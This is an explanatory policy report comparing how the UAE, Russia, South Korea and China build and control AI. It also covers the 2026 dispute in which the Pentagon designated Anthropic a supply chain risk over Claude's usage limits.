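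Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reports that a G42 subsidiary had finished the first two buildings, with a capacity of 200 megawatts, by 8 December 2026. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that engineers were starting to commission them. The Emirates had therefore built 4 per cent of the planned capacity in 19 months, partly during a war. That pace is a little faster than the one reported for Chinese builders but much slower than xAI's at the first Colossus, although xAI started with an existing, empty factory.

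The alliance that brought the chips also made the campus a target. In March 2026 Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, damaging two Amazon data centres in the Emirates. A month later the Iranian armed forces named Stargate as a target in a video that showed how close it was to an air base used by American aircraft. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that planners now wanted several smaller sites around the country, some of them underground. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan, and the December announcement still referred to a next phase at the original campus.

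American AI companies also depend on the UAE to some extent, because they want Emirati money. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, state investors and energy companies. Funds in the region were also discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026).

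### Russian AI before and after the sanctions

Russia was already authoritarian when its technology industry was doing well. Yandex ran the country's leading search engine, was listed on Nasdaq and developed self-driving cars. In June 2022 it published a language model with 100 billion parameters, trained on Nvidia chips, that was one of the largest anyone could then download.

Western governments cut off Russia's supply of AI chips after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. A source with inside knowledge told RFE/RL (2025), an American-funded broadcaster, that the state-controlled bank Sber had gathered about 9,000 graphics chips since the invasion, a figure RFE/RL could not confirm. Microsoft bought nearly 500,000 such chips in 2024 alone. Russia's imports of graphics processors and other AI-related chips were 84 per cent lower in 2024 than before the war, according to the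 Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad*, though this figure leaves out some shipments through third countries.

Smuggling filled part of the gap for a time. An investigation by the exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe, cited in bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026), found that smuggled imports had fallen from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026. Chinese chipmakers serve their home customers first, so Russian companies may wait years for Chinese chips. Money and electricity are also scarce. Russian companies together have $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion for AI hardware, while four American companies planned at least $635 billion of capital spending for 2026. Utilities around Moscow are refusing to connect new data centres to the grid.

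More than 100,000 technology workers have left Russia since 2022, according to Gateway House's *The Kremlin*. The figure is somewhat more credible because Gateway House, an Indian think tank, is otherwise impressed by how much Russia has built under sanctions.

### What happened to Yandex's owners

The Russian state had influence over Yandex long before it invaded Ukraine. In 2009 Yandex gave Sber a golden share that could block the sale of a large stake, and in 2019 it transferred this power to a foundation with a say over who could control the company. After the invasion, Yandex's Dutch parent spent about two years negotiating its exit from Russia. The Kremlin demanded a discount of at least 50 per cent on sales of foreign-owned assets, according to The Star's *Yandex split finalised as Russian assets sold in $5.4 billion deal* (2024). A group of Russian investors agreed to pay 475 billion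 roubles, or $5.2 billion, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex NV Says Completed First Phase of Russian Divestment* (2024).

Yandex's parent company kept four businesses outside Russia, including one in cloud computing, and renamed itself Nebius. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, runs it from the Netherlands. In 2025 Nebius signed a multibillion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with computing power for AI. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, the economist Kiselev (2026) argues that a company based in Russia could not have won such a contract even without sanctions, because no global corporation would let Russian agencies near its data. This is plausible, but leaving Russia gave Nebius access to chips, Western investors and better courts, and we cannot tell from its success which of these mattered most.

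Other owners fared worse. Oleg Tinkov, founder of the digital bank now called T-Bank, publicly condemned the invasion. He says the government then forced him to sell his 35 per cent stake without letting him negotiate the price. Family ties to Vladimir Putin help some people. His daughter, Katerina Tikhonova, directs the AI institute at Moscow State University and oversees a significant part of the country's AI research, according to T-invariant's *"Sovereign" AI on Chinese Chips*.

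### Where the Russian models stand

Sber's flagship model in 2026 is GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, and Yandex's is YandexGPT Pro 5.1, according to Huxiu's *消失的大国* (2026), a Chinese commentary. It reports that Yandex's browser, which includes the company's Alice AI assistant, has 71 million monthly users. Sber and Yandex hold most of the Russian market because ChatGPT is officially unavailable there.

Most Russian models are built on Chinese ones. Yandex's documentation says that it started training from the parameters of Qwen models rather than from random ones, as is normal. For Alice AI, this made training about ten times faster. Novaya Gazeta Europe found that models from T-Bank, the phone company MTS and the online retailer Wildberries also build on Qwen. GigaChat was the only main Russian model not built on a Chinese one, though its developers took inspiration from DeepSeek's V3. GigaChat failed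 some fairly basic tasks in the newspaper's tests.

Anton Frolov, who leads generative AI at Sber, gives a more flattering estimate. He told a state broadcaster in October 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and perhaps 12 months behind the best American ones, and he mainly blamed the shortage of chips (Feshchuk 2026, *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*). He is judging his own product, and outsiders have questioned Sber's results before. *Import AI 417* (Clark 2025) found that GigaChat's open-weight models scored well below older Qwen and Llama models, and doubted the far higher scores that the developers reported for their closed models. A lag in months is also a poor measure of Russian ability, because a company can download a recent Chinese model and build on it.

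Russian businesses often choose Chinese models, even on Yandex's own platform for business customers. Yandex's models handled only 54 per cent of tokens there in the first half of 2026, while Qwen handled 21.2 per cent and DeepSeek 13.5 per cent, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). If the Yandex models on the platform also started from Qwen, nearly nine tokens in ten came from models with Chinese origins. Some companies break the rules to use American models. CNews' *Российский бизнес тратит 100-150 миллионов в месяц на «серый» доступ* (2026) puts Russian businesses' spending on unofficial access to foreign AI at 100 million to 150 million a month, which is less than $2 million if the figures are in roubles.

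The government has responded by rewarding national control. A law that took effect in September 2026 defines "sovereign" models, which a Russian company must be able to reproduce in full, and "national" ones, which may contain foreign open-source parts. Both must pass a check for consistency with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Sber hopes to sell its systems to countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America that cannot afford to build their own, but has admitted that its systems may be slower and less advanced than the best foreign models.

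Russians can still criticise some of this. Before the law took effect, Natalya Kasperskaya, who runs a software company and lobbies for the industry, wrote that it would protect the dominance of Sber and Yandex and cause the domestic AI industry to collapse.

### South Korea's knockout competition

In June 2025 South Korea's science ministry launched a competition to develop Korean models that perform at least 95 per cent as well as the world's best. It chose five teams, gave them access to Nvidia chips and planned to eliminate some at each round until two remained. In January 2026 it dropped the teams led by the internet company Naver and the games developer NC. Naver had used a component trained by Alibaba, which broke the rule that teams develop their own models. A start-up called Motif Technologies won the vacant place.

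The second round, in August, awarded up to 40 points for test results, 35 for experts' assessments and 25 for users' assessments. The Artificial Analysis index accounted for 25 of the 40 points for test results. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) gives the four teams' scores on that index.

| Team | Model | Index score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | Eliminated |
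| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | Advanced |

The ministry thus eliminated the team with the best index score. It said Motif's model was less usable and less ready for practical applications than the others. Only four points separated the best and worst teams on tests, 2.4 on experts' assessments and five on users' assessments. Critics suspected that someone had tuned a model to the tests, but Artificial Analysis told the ministry it had found no evidence of this, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (Ahn, 2026). Officials drew a panel of 185 members of the public by lot and checked them for conflicts of interest. The panel supplied up to ten of the points for users' assessments, but the ministry said its votes did not change the result.

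Motif filed a formal objection and demanded the detailed scores, but the three other teams went on to the third round. The programme's stated target was performance close to the frontier, and Motif was the closest by the main international measure, though a government may reasonably prefer a useful model to one that does well on tests.

Each remaining team got the use of about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the second half of 2026, at a cost of about 40 billion won ($30 million). This is far too little to catch the leading American companies. In September the ministry began to review its own design, and it reportedly might cancel the last round. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had already said the evaluation system was behind global standards. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, rejected the explanation that AI had changed since 2025. He wrote that American and Chinese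 AI had been advancing then too, and that "what was lacking was our strategy" (quoted in Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

A few days later the ministry announced a second, much larger project. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the state will invest 4.7 trillion won, with 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and the rest for training data. The chip budget comes to about $290,000 a chip, so it presumably covers much more than the chips. Companies must match the state's money, and the state will take equity in return. The old competition will continue, with more emphasis on models for particular industries. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that it should have two finalists in February 2027, a month before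 the new project starts.

### Comparing the three

| | United Arab Emirates | Russia | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Oil wealth, and a data-centre project worth about $30 billion | $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion for AI hardware across all companies | $3.5 billion of state money planned, plus matching private money |
| Chips | Nvidia's best, if Washington agrees | Cut off, with little smuggling left | Nvidia's best |
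| Talent | Recruits heavily abroad | More than 100,000 technology workers gone since 2022 | Many engineers at home, with a small net loss abroad |
| Freedom to criticise | Very little | Some on technology policy, almost none on the war | Wide |
| State and companies | The ruling family and state funds direct the main company | The state owns half of Sber and helped push out Yandex's foreign owners | The state funds companies and judges them, and will soon own shares |
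| Models in 2026 | Mostly small open-weight models | Mostly built on Chinese models | The best outside the United States and China, by the ministry's account |

The Emirates and Russia differ much more in their access to chips than in their political systems. But despite their chips and money, the Emirates have not built better models than South Korea, where one developer, Motif, is a start-up with a small research staff. South Korea's advantage probably comes from its engineers and its large electronics and internet companies, which fits Ding's emphasis on a broad base of skills.

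Kiselev claims that countries where a small circle holds all the power are bound to stagnate technologically. He cites the historian Loren Graham, who told a Russian business forum in 2016 that the country wanted "the milk without the cow", meaning new technology without secure property, political competition and independent courts. Kiselev's claim fits Russia well. VK, a social media company that the state supports and shields from competition, has lost more than 80 per cent of its share value in five years. A small circle also holds power in the Emirates, but foreign companies keep investing there. They can take many commercial disputes to the financial free zones' special courts, which apply English-style law. Investors may care more about whether a ruler keeps agreements with them than about whether the country holds elections.

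The Emirates are also evidence against the idea that talented people go where they can speak freely. According to Stanford's 2025 AI Index, the country gained about four AI specialists per 10,000 LinkedIn members in 2024, while South Korea had a small net loss. High pay and low taxes can evidently make up for the lack of political freedom, at least for foreigners who can leave.

The Emirates provide some evidence for an authoritarian advantage. They committed land, power and money to a huge project without a long public argument, and kept building during a war. They also have the highest rate of AI use in Microsoft's estimates, though small, rich democracies come close. But a democracy can copy the approach. South Korea picked national champions, gave them scarce chips and is about to invest billions in a new project. More of this happens in public in South Korea, where Motif could challenge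 the officials who eliminated it from the programme and a politician could ridicule the minister's strategy. The open argument did not save Motif, and it may have made the programme less predictable for the remaining companies. It may also have helped the ministry to admit within 16 months that its first design was too small.

Three countries are too few to show how much of this comes from politics. South Korea is a treaty ally of the United States and makes most of the advanced memory that Nvidia's chips need, so Washington has strong reasons to keep supplying it with chips. The sanctions on Russia followed an invasion ordered by a president whom no court or parliament could restrain, so its political system may have damaged its AI industry indirectly, through the war. To separate the effect of the sanctions from that of the political system, researchers would need a democracy that Washington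 had also cut off from chips, and no such country exists.

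## How Beijing tightened its control of AI companies in 2026

China's government relies on private companies for its best AI models, but it has punished private technology companies before. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Jack Ma's payments company, two days before trading was due to start. Ma had publicly criticised them the month before. The crackdown then spread to online shopping, games, private tutoring and ride-hailing. Regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.7 billion) in 2021. In 2022 they fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan and accused it of only pretending to obey, according to *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment* (Nye and Sun, 2026).

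The damage is hard to measure. The data company IT Juzi counted 51,302 new start-ups in 2018 and 1,202 in 2023, according to figures the Financial Times published in 2024. The real fall was almost certainly smaller, because young companies often appear in such databases years after they start. The count was also falling before the campaign began, and zero-Covid hurt business. Economists led by Ke Rong ran a better test by comparing internet platforms with other industries before and after new antitrust guidelines in February 2021. They found that the guidelines reduced venture investment in platform start-ups.

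The government changed its tone in February 2025, when Xi Jinping met the heads of leading technology companies, with Ma in the audience. A law to promote the private economy followed in April. Nye and Sun point out that Xi also told private companies to align their thinking with the party's, though many observers took the meeting and the law as a retreat.

### The tools

Party cells are the oldest means of control. The party expects any company with at least three party members to set up a cell, and company law requires employers to let it operate. By the party's own count, 73 per cent of private companies had a cell at the end of 2017. In state-owned companies, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. A private company's cell has no such right and spends much of its time on study sessions and recruitment, but it gives officials a regular contact inside the company.

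A golden share gives the state a formal say in a company's decisions. In 2021, a company owned by three state bodies bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. In 2023, a fund linked to the internet regulator took 1 per cent of an Alibaba media subsidiary. Such stakes are valuable for the board seat and the information that comes with it.

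The state also offers money and computing power. A national AI fund started in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). Cities give vouchers for time on AI chips to start-ups in favoured fields such as robotics or brain-computer interfaces. Shenzhen issued vouchers worth nearly 200 million yuan in March 2025, and Shanghai followed with a 6 billion yuan programme that can cover a company's entire bill for renting chips.

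Nye and Sun conclude that the state has "commanding leverage" over computing power, which is probably true for small companies. But Alibaba alone planned to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years, more than 60 times the value of Shanghai's vouchers. Permits matter more to the largest companies, which need official approval to launch a chatbot or import Nvidia chips. Most of the changes in 2026 extended the permit system.

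### State money in Moonshot

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has 13 direct shareholders in its Beijing company, including its founder, Yang Zhilin, several investment funds and the internet company Tencent. None is a government body. But *Built and Owned* (2026), a report by WireScreen, which sells ownership data, traced the investors behind each shareholder and found 18 government bodies with indirect stakes totalling 18.1 per cent. The national pension reserve fund held 7.4 per cent, Shenzhen's finance bureau 2.7, the central agency that supervises state-owned companies 1.3, the city of Yangzhou 1.0 and Shanghai's state assets agency 0.8. The other 13 held between 0.1 and 0.6 per cent each.

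WireScreen calculated the 18.1 per cent figure, which appears in no filing, from the holdings filed at each layer of ownership. For example, a city that owned half of a fund with 11.8 per cent of Moonshot would have 0.5 × 11.8 = 5.9 per cent. The published figures are consistent, since the five named bodies add up to 13.2 per cent and leave a plausible 4.9 per cent for the other 13. This checks only the arithmetic, and confirming the holdings would require rebuilding every ownership chain from the Chinese company register.

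Cheng (2026), in *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups*, reported in May that two state-backed funds and the state-owned phone company China Mobile had become Moonshot shareholders. This report and a register that lists no government bodies can both be right, because WireScreen counts state enterprises and state-guided funds separately, and investors can also buy shares in a holding company abroad, which Chinese filings leave out. Because shares can be held abroad, 18.1 per cent of the Beijing company is not necessarily 18.1 per cent of the whole business.

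A stake of that size does not bring control either. Yang owns more than half of the Beijing company, and a pension fund that invests through a partnership normally leaves decisions to the partnership's managers. WireScreen's figures for four companies show that the size of a state holding is only loosely related to the influence it brings.

| Company | Founders' position | State holding |
|---|---|---|
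| DeepSeek | 81.6% | 0.28%, reportedly the only outside stake with a vote |
| Moonshot | 51.8% | 18.1%, all of it indirect |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | 30.2%, held by eight shareholders acting together | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |
| MiniMax | 22.7% of shares, with extra voting rights | None recorded |

The Z.AI figures are the easiest to verify because WireScreen took them from the company's listing prospectus.

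DeepSeek sold shares to outsiders for the first time in June 2026. Cheng had written in May that the company wanted more than 50 billion yuan at a valuation above 350 billion, and that a state fund was in talks to lead the round. At that valuation, a stake of 0.28 per cent would be worth about 1 billion yuan, or 2 per cent of the money DeepSeek was seeking. The commercial investors reportedly accepted non-voting shares and agreed not to sell them for five years. The state fund was the only outside investor to get a vote, though it cannot outvote Liang Wenfeng.

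### The order to undo the Manus sale

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research on its own. Its Chinese founders moved the headquarters to Singapore, cut their staff in China and sold the company to Meta for about $2 billion. According to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026), Meta completed the purchase in late December 2025, and China's commerce ministry announced a review on 8 January. CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control body, notes that the authorities reportedly barred Manus's chief executive from leaving China in March.

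On 27 April China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited Meta's $2 billion acquisition of the AI startup Manus and ordered the parties to withdraw. Its one-line notice, quoted in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026), gave no reasons. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, calls this probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign purchase of a Chinese AI company under investment rules from 2021. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, makes the informed guess that officials disregarded Manus's Singapore address because Chinese engineers had developed the technology largely in China, and because the company's move to Singapore looked like an attempt to avoid regulation.

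Beijing had little direct power over Meta, whose social networks it blocks, but Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers, and Beijing had power over founders who were in China or had family there. In June, early investors including Tencent planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). By September, Manus was independent again under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

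The government soon made the same route harder for others. A State Council regulation in force since 1 July covers investment abroad by individuals as well as companies. According to the Chinese law firm Han Kun, the regulation also controls what investors transfer across the border and creates a security review for outbound deals. A founder who sets up a company abroad in their own name could now need approval before moving the technology there.

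### Permission to travel

In May, Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval before going abroad. China had long placed such limits on nuclear scientists and the heads of state-owned companies. In September, according to a second Bloomberg report, the authorities began telling some founders and executives in AI and chips that their spouses and children needed approval too, even for short trips. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site that relayed this report, adds that this is not a blanket ban and that it is unclear whether the families of all restricted specialists are affected.

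Under exit rules that took effect on 15 September, the commerce ministry and other departments can now stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken technology export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security (*Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026, translated by Sinocism). The regulation sets no limit on the length of this ban, while bans for other offences last six months to three years.

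Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers who analysed the regulation, stress that it allows the authorities to keep people in China only for a violation, not because of their job or employer. If they are right, the regulation cannot justify requiring travel permits for engineers who have done nothing wrong, let alone for their children. An older law lets government departments stop anyone who might endanger national security from leaving, and that could cover almost any specialist. The authorities have not published the list of people affected or the criteria for putting someone on it.

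### From the July talks to the October draft

In June and July, the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.AI and other companies to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says the talks covered both closed and open models. Officials also suggested treating any leak of private AI technology as a national security offence and restricting who could fund start-ups. They worried that the United States might use Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is good at finding software flaws, against China.

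The proposal that followed on 16 October was milder. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of exports that are banned or need a licence. The bans would cover software that writes and alters malicious code by itself, agents built for defence or critical infrastructure, and the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. Models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading abilities, could need a licence. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max exceed that parameter count (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). DeepSeek's V3, from 2024, had only a third of that number.

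Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November, and the ministry had apparently not issued a final version by early December. But companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day the draft appeared. They must also register if a foreigner gains control of the technology's owner, as happened when Meta bought Manus. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration by 22 October, according to an account linked to the state broadcaster, cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

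The draft treats a large model differently depending on how it reaches foreign users. The commerce ministry said the test was whether restricted technology moves from China to another country.

| What the Chinese company does | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through a website, an app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model | No export licence |
| Puts a small version on a user's device | No export licence |
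| Installs a restricted model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence required |
| Publishes a model for anyone to download | Automatic licence |
| Exports the core technology of a model trained on sensitive national data | Banned |

When customers use a model online, its parameters stay on the company's computers, so the company can watch for misuse, cut customers off and keep charging them. Customers who receive the parameters can keep using them whatever Beijing or the company later decides. The exemption for online use therefore protects the companies' foreign sales at fairly low risk. The American order of June 2026, by contrast, also restricted foreigners' use of Anthropic's top models.

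The distinction is weaker than it looks, because a rival can distil a model from the answers it buys, as Chinese companies have done with American ones. The automatic licence for open release is also hard to reconcile with the aim of keeping technology in China, since a customer the ministry would have refused could download the model. Officials seem to have decided that worldwide use of Chinese models is worth the loss of control. The licence still gives them a record of what companies release and a procedure they could tighten later.

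### Coordination or flight

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, sees a coherent strategy behind these measures. In The Wire China, she describes "platform state capitalism", a term she developed with S. Alex Yang of London Business School. She compares the government to the owner of an app store because it attracts companies with subsidies, sets rules for how they deal with one another, and makes it hard for them to leave. On this view, the state invested in DeepSeek to tie its models more closely to Chinese chips. Each model that runs well on Huawei's hardware gives other developers a reason to buy that hardware, which gives Huawei money to improve it.

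Zhang's theory explains why the state would invest and impose exit controls in the same year. But the investment may have had little effect, since DeepSeek had given Huawei early access to its V4 model by February, months before the state fund bought its small stake. Zhang is also too quick to dismiss the waste and corruption in China's earlier semiconductor funds, since the latest of those funds provided the national AI fund's starting capital. She warns that a government with shares in an American AI company might hesitate to regulate it, but Beijing has the same conflict of interest, and fewer outsiders can expose it there.

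Others expect the controls to drive away founders and foreign money. Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) predicted a chilling effect across Chinese AI. The reasoning is that investors fund start-ups hoping to sell them, so they will pay less if the richest buyers are excluded. Ambitious engineers who may lose the freedom to travel once they become important also have a reason to leave before that happens, a point Bloomberg's September report made about people early in their careers.

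Chinese AI companies were still raising money in mid-2026. Moonshot raised more than $3.9 billion in the first five months of the year, and Z.AI and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January. But much of the new money was Chinese, and some of it came from the state. The developer StepFun dismantled its foreign holding structure in April under pressure from regulators, and Moonshot was reportedly considering the same. Washington also restricts American investment in Chinese AI, so Beijing is only partly responsible for any loss of foreign capital.

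Both readings could be right about different people. Beijing can coordinate companies already in China because they cannot easily leave, but the next generation of founders may start in Singapore or California. That loss would take years to appear in the figures, and nobody can count the companies that would otherwise have been founded in China.

### Obeying before the order

Nye and Sun argue that Beijing now needs fewer open punishments because companies practise "proactive alignment", adapting their products, spending and public statements to the state's aims before anyone tells them to. Older companies learned to do this from what happened to Alibaba and Didi. Newer ones, which Nye and Sun call "policy-native", were designed that way from the start.

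Their evidence includes Alibaba's 380 billion yuan plan, announced within days of Xi's meeting. They also cite DeepSeek, which took no foreign venture capital and published its models under a very permissive licence more than a year before a government report promised to support open-source AI. Z.AI trained its GLM-5 model entirely on Huawei chips, using 100,000 of them.

Most of these choices also made commercial sense. Amazon and Microsoft were spending heavily on AI data centres without instruction from Xi, and Alibaba's cloud revenue was soon growing by 34 per cent. DeepSeek gained users around the world by releasing its models openly. The United States had put Z.AI on an export blacklist in January 2025, so the company had few alternatives to Huawei. Nye and Sun count DeepSeek's early stockpile of about 10,000 advanced chips as alignment, but a company devoted to self-reliance would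 be unlikely to start by stockpiling foreign hardware.

A convincing test needs a case where profit and policy conflict, such as access to chips. There, companies have not followed Beijing very closely. Moonshot and others rented Nvidia chips abroad for as long as they could, while Beijing was pressing them to buy Chinese ones. Companies probably anticipate the state's wishes when they lose little by doing so or when the threat is serious. Nye and Sun's evidence does not establish their stronger claim that alignment is now the main aim and profit comes second.

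Even the weaker version matters for accountability. If a company drops a product because it expects officials to object, there is no order for a journalist to publish or a court to review.

### Bargaining and appeal

Companies have some influence over the rules. The commerce ministry says it took advice from the main companies before publishing the October draft. Officials had discussed limits on both closed and open models in July, but the draft did not restrict online sales or open release, the two things the companies most needed. The government may have reached the same position by itself, because it wants foreign developers to use Chinese models. If lobbying made the difference, it happened in private meetings, and the public cannot tell what the companies offered in return. The companies have influence as advisers that the state wants to succeed, but regulators punished Didi after it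 went ahead with its New York listing without their approval.

Under China's Foreign Investment Law, a security review decision like the one on Manus is final, and Manus's owners received only a one-line statement. American law also bars courts from reviewing a president's decision to block a foreign purchase. But in 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company forced to sell its wind farms, had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

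A citizen barred from leaving China has a little more protection on paper. The new exit rules require officials to tell the person in writing the facts and reasons behind the ban and how to challenge it, unless doing so might affect national security. Because these bans are meant to protect technological security, officials could claim that exception in most of the relevant cases. A person who receives a notice from the commerce ministry must normally first ask the ministry to reconsider. They can then sue in a court that the party supervises or appeal to the State Council, whose ruling is final.

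Chinese citizens have better chances against companies. In 2019 a law professor, Guo Bing, sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou that required facial recognition for entry, and in November 2020 the court ordered the park to delete his facial data. Tighter state control can help users too. In September 2026 the internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' conversations to Anthropic's Claude, according to Internetua, a Ukrainian news site. Anthropic said the material included names, email addresses and confidential business information. The inquiry followed a report by Anthropic, an American competitor, because users had no way of knowing where their conversations had gone.

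## The Pentagon and Anthropic: a military that depends on a private supplier

American companies can publicly turn down government work, as Google did in 2018. Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Thousands of its employees signed a letter of protest, and some resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

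The refusal did the Pentagon little harm, because Google's part of the project was small and other companies, including the data company Palantir, took over the work. In February 2025 Google deleted both pledges, and its executives wrote that companies and governments in democracies should work together on AI that supports national security. That July, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI each won a Pentagon AI contract worth up to $200 million.

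### What Anthropic would and would not allow

Anthropic was a willing military supplier. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) sets out a history that both sides mostly accept. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had passed an 18-month vetting for top-secret work. Its terms let military users do things with Claude that ordinary customers could not, such as offensive cyber operations.

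The terms always forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system chooses and attacks targets by itself. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract, because it could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to put Claude on a new platform called GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei defended them in emails to Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, writing that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous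 warfare, where a mistake could be grave.

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. AEI's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* gives the deadline as 180 days.

A military operation made the dispute worse. On 3 January American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, reportedly with help from Claude. An Anthropic executive then questioned a contractor about Claude's role. Michael took this as a sign that the company might disable its software during a war. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and the government does not dispute that Amodei told the department he had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

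### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, the department would declare it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February. In his statement, quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, he pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

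More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the military up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. The UnPopulist's *Trump Wants to Destroy Anthropic Because It Is Doing Congress’ Job* points out that Amazon, which hosts Claude on its cloud service, is a military contractor, so Hegseth's order might have destroyed Anthropic. Within hours the United States began striking Iran, reportedly with Claude's help.

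On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The department and its contractors could no longer buy Claude for the systems those laws cover. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael was still sending Amodei draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

### Two laws with different definitions

Congress wrote both laws to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems. According to Amodei, the government had never before applied the label to an American company. CFR's *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* adds that no Chinese AI company had received it either.

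| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What it protects | National security systems | A wider range of information technology |
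| Notice to the company | The law does not require any in advance | Required in advance, unless the need is urgent |
| Where the company can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Trial court set the designation aside on 27 August | Appeals court upheld the designation, 2–1, on 25 September |

Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts, and it did so on the same day, 9 March.

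### The California ruling

Lin found that Anthropic did not meet Section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. Michael had written a four-page memo warning that the company might disable Claude during a battle or hide a back door in it. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. A new version replaces the old one only after the department and its cloud providers have tested it. By the time Lin ruled, the government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, but it still argued that it could not trust Anthropic.

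She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to prove that it had engaged in protected speech, that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government could then win only by proving that it would have done the same if Anthropic had stayed silent.

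Much of the evidence came from the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The same two limits had applied for about two years, during which the department praised Claude and raised no security concern.

The government answered that it had acted only after Anthropic refused a contract term. That is its strongest argument, because Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without any penalty. But the government had also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin concluded that signing the contract would not have removed this supposed risk, so the refusal alone could not explain the ban.

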